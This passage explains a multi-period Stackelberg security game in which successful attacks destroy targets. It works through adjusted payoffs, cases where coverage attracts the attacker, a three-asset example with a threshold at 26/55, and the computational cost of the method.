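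With the payoffs implied by the paper's other figures, the common-attack-value formula gives coverage of about (0.11, 0.24, 0.37, 0.28). Attacking any tank is then worth 3.33 to the attacker, whereas attacking the third tank is worth 7 under the paper's coverage. The paper also has the defender choose its coverage after observing the attack probabilities, which reverses the order of play in a Stackelberg game.

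The first version of *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025), from December 2025, extended the model to any number of tanks but still allowed only one attack. In its example with eight tanks, the attacker gets 4 from the eighth tank if it is unprotected and 5 if it is protected. Protecting that tank therefore attracts the attacker, but only because of the payoffs chosen for the example. The October 2026 revision lets successful attacks remove assets and shows how this can produce the same effect with ordinary payoffs.

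### Adding the future to each payoff

The attrition game lasts a fixed number of periods. In each period, the defender announces coverage probabilities for the surviving targets, and the attacker sees them and strikes one target. The attack removes the target unless it is covered. The defender can't commit in advance to coverage probabilities for later periods, although a defender who could would do at least as well.

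Let S be the set of surviving targets and S∖k the same set without target k. Let V_a(S) and V_d(S) be the players' expected total payoffs from the next period onwards if the targets in S are still there, and let δ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The attacker's total expected payoff from striking target k is then

- Uc_a(k) + δ V_a(S) if k is covered;
- Uu_a(k) + δ V_a(S∖k) if k is uncovered.

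The defender's payoffs change in the same way. Once the future values are known, each target has four fixed payoffs again, and the period is a one-shot allocation problem. Nothing follows the last period, so the defender solves it first, for every set of targets that might survive. It uses the results to adjust the payoffs in the previous period, and works backwards to the start.

The running example shows the calculation for two periods, one protection unit and δ = 1. In the second period, the attacker can expect 2.5 if all three servers survive, 0.67 if A is gone, 1.33 if B is gone and 2 if C is gone. The first-period payoffs become:

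| Server | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Adjusted swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 0.67 = 8.67 | −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 | 8.17 |
| B | 6 + 1.33 = 7.33 | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 | 8.83 |
| C | 3 + 2 = 5 | −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 | 4.5 |

The coverage formula now gives about (0.526, 0.335, 0.139) instead of (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). The attacker loses the fewest future opportunities by destroying C, so C becomes relatively more attractive and needs more protection. The attacker gets a total of 4.37 over the two periods, less than the 5 it would get if servers always survived.

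Iqbal and colleagues show that the common attack value v alone still determines the whole coverage when every surviving target is in the attack set. The defender's payoff from an attack on any one target is linear in v, so the best v lies at one end of its feasible range. When some targets fall outside the attack set, the defender has to solve linear programs, much like the separate programs for each target in the one-shot game.

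### When protection attracts the attacker

The attacker's adjusted payoff swing at target k is

ΔU_a(k) − δ [V_a(S) − V_a(S∖k)].

The first term is what the attacker loses in this period if k is covered. The square bracket is what it would lose in later periods if k were gone. Coverage normally deters an attack because the first term is larger. But the swing is negative when

δ [V_a(S) − V_a(S∖k)] > ΔU_a(k).

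In that case, protecting target k makes it more attractive to attack, because the attacker would rather fail now and still have the target later than succeed and lose it.

A negative swing violates one of the standard model's two sign assumptions. ORIGAMI, which adds coverage to make targets less attractive, is then no longer reliable.

### The three-asset example

Iqbal and colleagues illustrate this with three assets, two periods and one protection unit. The following attacker payoffs reproduce their coverage probabilities and threshold exactly.

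| Asset | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | −7 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | −7 | 11 |

A defender who ignores the second period uses coverage (5/13, 4/13, 4/13). Each asset is then worth 8/13, or about 0.62, to the attacker in the first period.

Asset 1 is worth little to the attacker, but a failed attack on it carries no penalty. If it disappears, the attacker has to strike asset 2 or 3 in the second period. The defender covers each of them half the time, so the attacker's expected payoff is (4 − 7)/2 = −1.5. Losing asset 1 therefore lowers the attacker's expected second-period payoff from 0.62 to −1.5, a drop of about 2.12, while a successful attack on it adds only 1 in the first period.

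If asset 2 or 3 disappears instead, the attacker expects 1/3 in the second period. With δ = 1, its total payoffs are:

| Asset struck first | Uncovered | Covered | Adjusted swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 | −1.12 |
| 2 or 3 | 4 + 0.33 = 4.33 | −7 + 0.62 = −6.38 | 10.72 |

The lowest total to which the defender can hold the attacker is −0.5, and this requires leaving asset 1 unprotected. Assets 2 and 3 each need enough coverage to bring them down to −0.5 as well:

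(4.33 + 0.5)/10.72 ≈ 0.451, or exactly 377/836.

The coverage is therefore (0, 377/836, 377/836), which uses about 90% of the budget. With the short-sighted coverage, the attacker could strike asset 2 or 3 and expect a total of 1.04.

The remaining tenth of a unit has no good use if the defender would rather have the attacker strike asset 2 or 3 than asset 1. Adding it to asset 1 would attract the attacker to that asset, and so would splitting it between assets 2 and 3. If the defender added it to only one of assets 2 and 3, the attacker could still strike the other, but the defender would gain nothing.

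The defender also left part of its budget unused in the earlier example with a slow intruder on server A, but A was already fully covered, whereas here no asset is close to full coverage. If the defender preferred an attack on asset 1 and gained from stopping it, it would spend the spare protection there, because doing so would both attract the attacker and make the attack more likely to fail.

### The threshold at 26/55

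The adjusted swing at asset 1 is 1 − (55/26)δ. It is positive when the future counts for little and falls to zero at δ = 26/55, about 0.473. The table shows the first-period coverage for a defender who prefers attacks on asset 2 or 3.

| Discount factor | Coverage of assets 1, 2 and 3 | Unused budget | Attacker's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.385, 0.308, 0.308 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.338, 0.331, 0.331 | 0 | 0.47 |
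| Just below 0.473 | 0.288, 0.356, 0.356 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Just above 0.473 | 0, 0.356, 0.356 | 0.288 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0, 0.406, 0.406 | 0.189 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0, 0.451, 0.451 | 0.098 | −0.5 |

At the threshold, the coverage of asset 1 drops from 0.288 to zero, but neither player's payoff jumps. Asset 1 is worth 16/55 to the attacker whether it is covered or not, so any coverage between 0 and about 0.288 is equally good for the defender. The defender should use all of that protection below the threshold and none above it.

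A defender who misjudges the discount factor near the threshold may therefore choose a very different plan, but the mistake does little harm. If δ is 0.5 and the defender still uses the coverage from just below the threshold, the attacker's total payoff is 0.30 instead of 0.25.

The unused share is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as δ rises. A higher δ gives the second period more weight, which makes an unprotected asset 1 less attractive to attack, so assets 2 and 3 need more coverage to be equally unattractive.

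### If the attacker can decline

The example depends on the attacker having to strike in every period, even at an expected loss. Iqbal and colleagues also consider an attacker who may do nothing and get 0. Once asset 1 is gone, this attacker would do nothing rather than attack asset 2 or 3 for a payoff of −1.5. Losing asset 1 as a target then lowers its second-period payoff by only 8/13, less than the 1 it gains from a successful attack. With δ = 1, the adjusted swing is 1 − 8/13 = 5/13, so protection deters the attacker again. (The paper gives this swing as 395/2912, which is also positive.) Iqbal and colleagues found no reversal in several thousand random cases with this option either.

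A short argument explains why the option matters so much in a two-period game. If target k survives, the defender can always guard the other targets exactly as it would if k were gone. The attacker's future gain from k's survival is therefore at most Uu_a(k) − V_a(S∖k), or zero if that is negative. For protection to attract the attacker, this gain must exceed the current swing, Uu_a(k) − Uc_a(k). It follows that

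V_a(S∖k) < Uc_a(k).

A reversal requires the attacker's expected payoff without k to be lower than its payoff from attacking k when k is covered. An attacker who can decline to attack never expects less than 0, so k must then be profitable to attack even when covered.

Such targets may exist, for example in a network with only one server worth attacking. If the server is uncovered, an attack gains 6 and destroys it. If it is covered, the attacker still copies most of the data and gains 5, but the server survives. With two periods, one protection unit and δ = 1, attacking the covered server gives the attacker 5 now and at least 5 later, while attacking it uncovered gives only 6. Protection therefore attracts this attacker even though attacking is optional. The random tests suggest that reversals are uncommon when the attacker has a choice, but they don't rule them out.

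### Which attackers have to strike

Most criminals who attack for profit can wait or look for another victim if a company's systems are well protected. The stealthy attacker in the model of Zhang and colleagues can also decline to attack, and leaves alone any server that the defender resets often enough.

Some attackers have less choice. A worm that spreads automatically keeps attacking whatever it finds, and a military unit may have orders to strike on a set schedule. An intruder with a stolen password that is about to expire may have to act before it does.

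The reversal requires an attacker who is forced to strike but also plans ahead and cares about keeping a target for later. A simple worm doesn't plan ahead, and an intruder with a single chance has no later attack to protect. The closest match is an attacker running a long campaign who must attack in every period and is penalised for failures. Even then, the target must remain available after a failed attack. If the defender responds by removing the vulnerable service, the attacker has nothing to preserve.

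Against other attackers, the loss of targets can still change the best coverage, as it does in the running example. But the defender has less reason to expect that protection will attract an attack, and so less reason to leave part of its budget unused.

### The number of surviving sets

With N targets and H periods, the method may have to solve a one-shot problem for every non-empty set of targets in every period, or H(2^N − 1) problems in total. That is 14 problems for three targets and two periods, but about 5.4 billion for 30 targets and five periods. Each additional target roughly doubles the number.

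Many of these sets can't occur in a short game, because the attacker destroys at most one target per period. Starting from 30 targets, a five-period game can reach only 36,955 combinations of period and surviving set, and a two-period game only 32. Targets with identical payoffs reduce the work further, since only the number of survivors among them matters. This method still can't solve a long campaign against many different targets, even though each individual problem is easy to solve.
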